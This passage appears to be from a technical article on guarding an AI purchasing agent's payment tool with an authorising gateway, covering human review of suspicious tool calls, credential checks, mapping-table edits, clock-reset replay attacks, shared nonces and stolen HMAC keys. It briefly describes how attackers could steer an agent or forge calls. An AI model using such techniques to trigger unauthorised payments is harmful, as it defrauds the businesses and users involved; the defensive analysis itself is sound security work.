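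Asking for more proof works only if the answer is a credential or a signed approval. If the model asks "Are you a person?", the reply is another self-declared label. Asking also causes a delay, which may be acceptable if the operator asks only about risky actions. Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that sent suspicious tool calls to a person for review. During ordinary work, it sent 8 of 899 calls for review and blocked one. In their attack tests with GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack succeeded when the defence was in place. But its rules covered few of the tools used in the ordinary tasks, so a payment agent might interrupt people more often.

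It seems best for the purchasing agent to let an unknown caller submit an invoice, but to ask for a credential before accepting a payment order and refuse the order if the caller cannot present one. The nightly job cannot respond to a request for proof, so the gateway should alert an administrator when the job's certificate fails to renew.

### Trusting the gateway, its table, its clock and its keys

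The gateway has to be the only route to the payment tool, and its checks have to be running. Oswal and Cadeddu found that one of their own verifiers had checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. An operator can catch this by regularly sending a request with a false credential and confirming that the gateway refuses it. The operator also has to place some trust in the host program, because if one program serves several users, an attacker who controls it could attach the owner's current message identifier to a call that a guest prompted.

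Anyone who can edit the mapping table can reclassify an agent as a person, so edits need the same second approval as SPIRE's registration entries. The log should also record which version of the table the gateway used, because otherwise an auditor may judge an old payment by a class assigned later.

The gateway's clock determines which messages count as fresh. If it runs more than five minutes fast, aiAuthZ will reject legitimate messages as too old. A clock that jumps backwards is more dangerous because it can let an attacker replay an old message. For example, if someone copies a message that the gateway accepted at 09:00, and a fault at 10:00 resets the clock to 09:00, the copy looks fresh again. The gateway may already have deleted the message's nonce, which it keeps for only a limited time. If the company runs several instances of the gateway, they need to share one list of nonces, or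 an attacker could send the same message to each.

Because aiAuthZ uses HMAC, an attacker who steals the user keys from the gateway can sign as any user. For the same reason, an auditor who does not trust the gateway's operator cannot tell whether an employee or the operator produced a valid code. Public-key signatures would avoid both problems, but an intruder who controlled the gateway could still change the mapping table or approve the payment directly.
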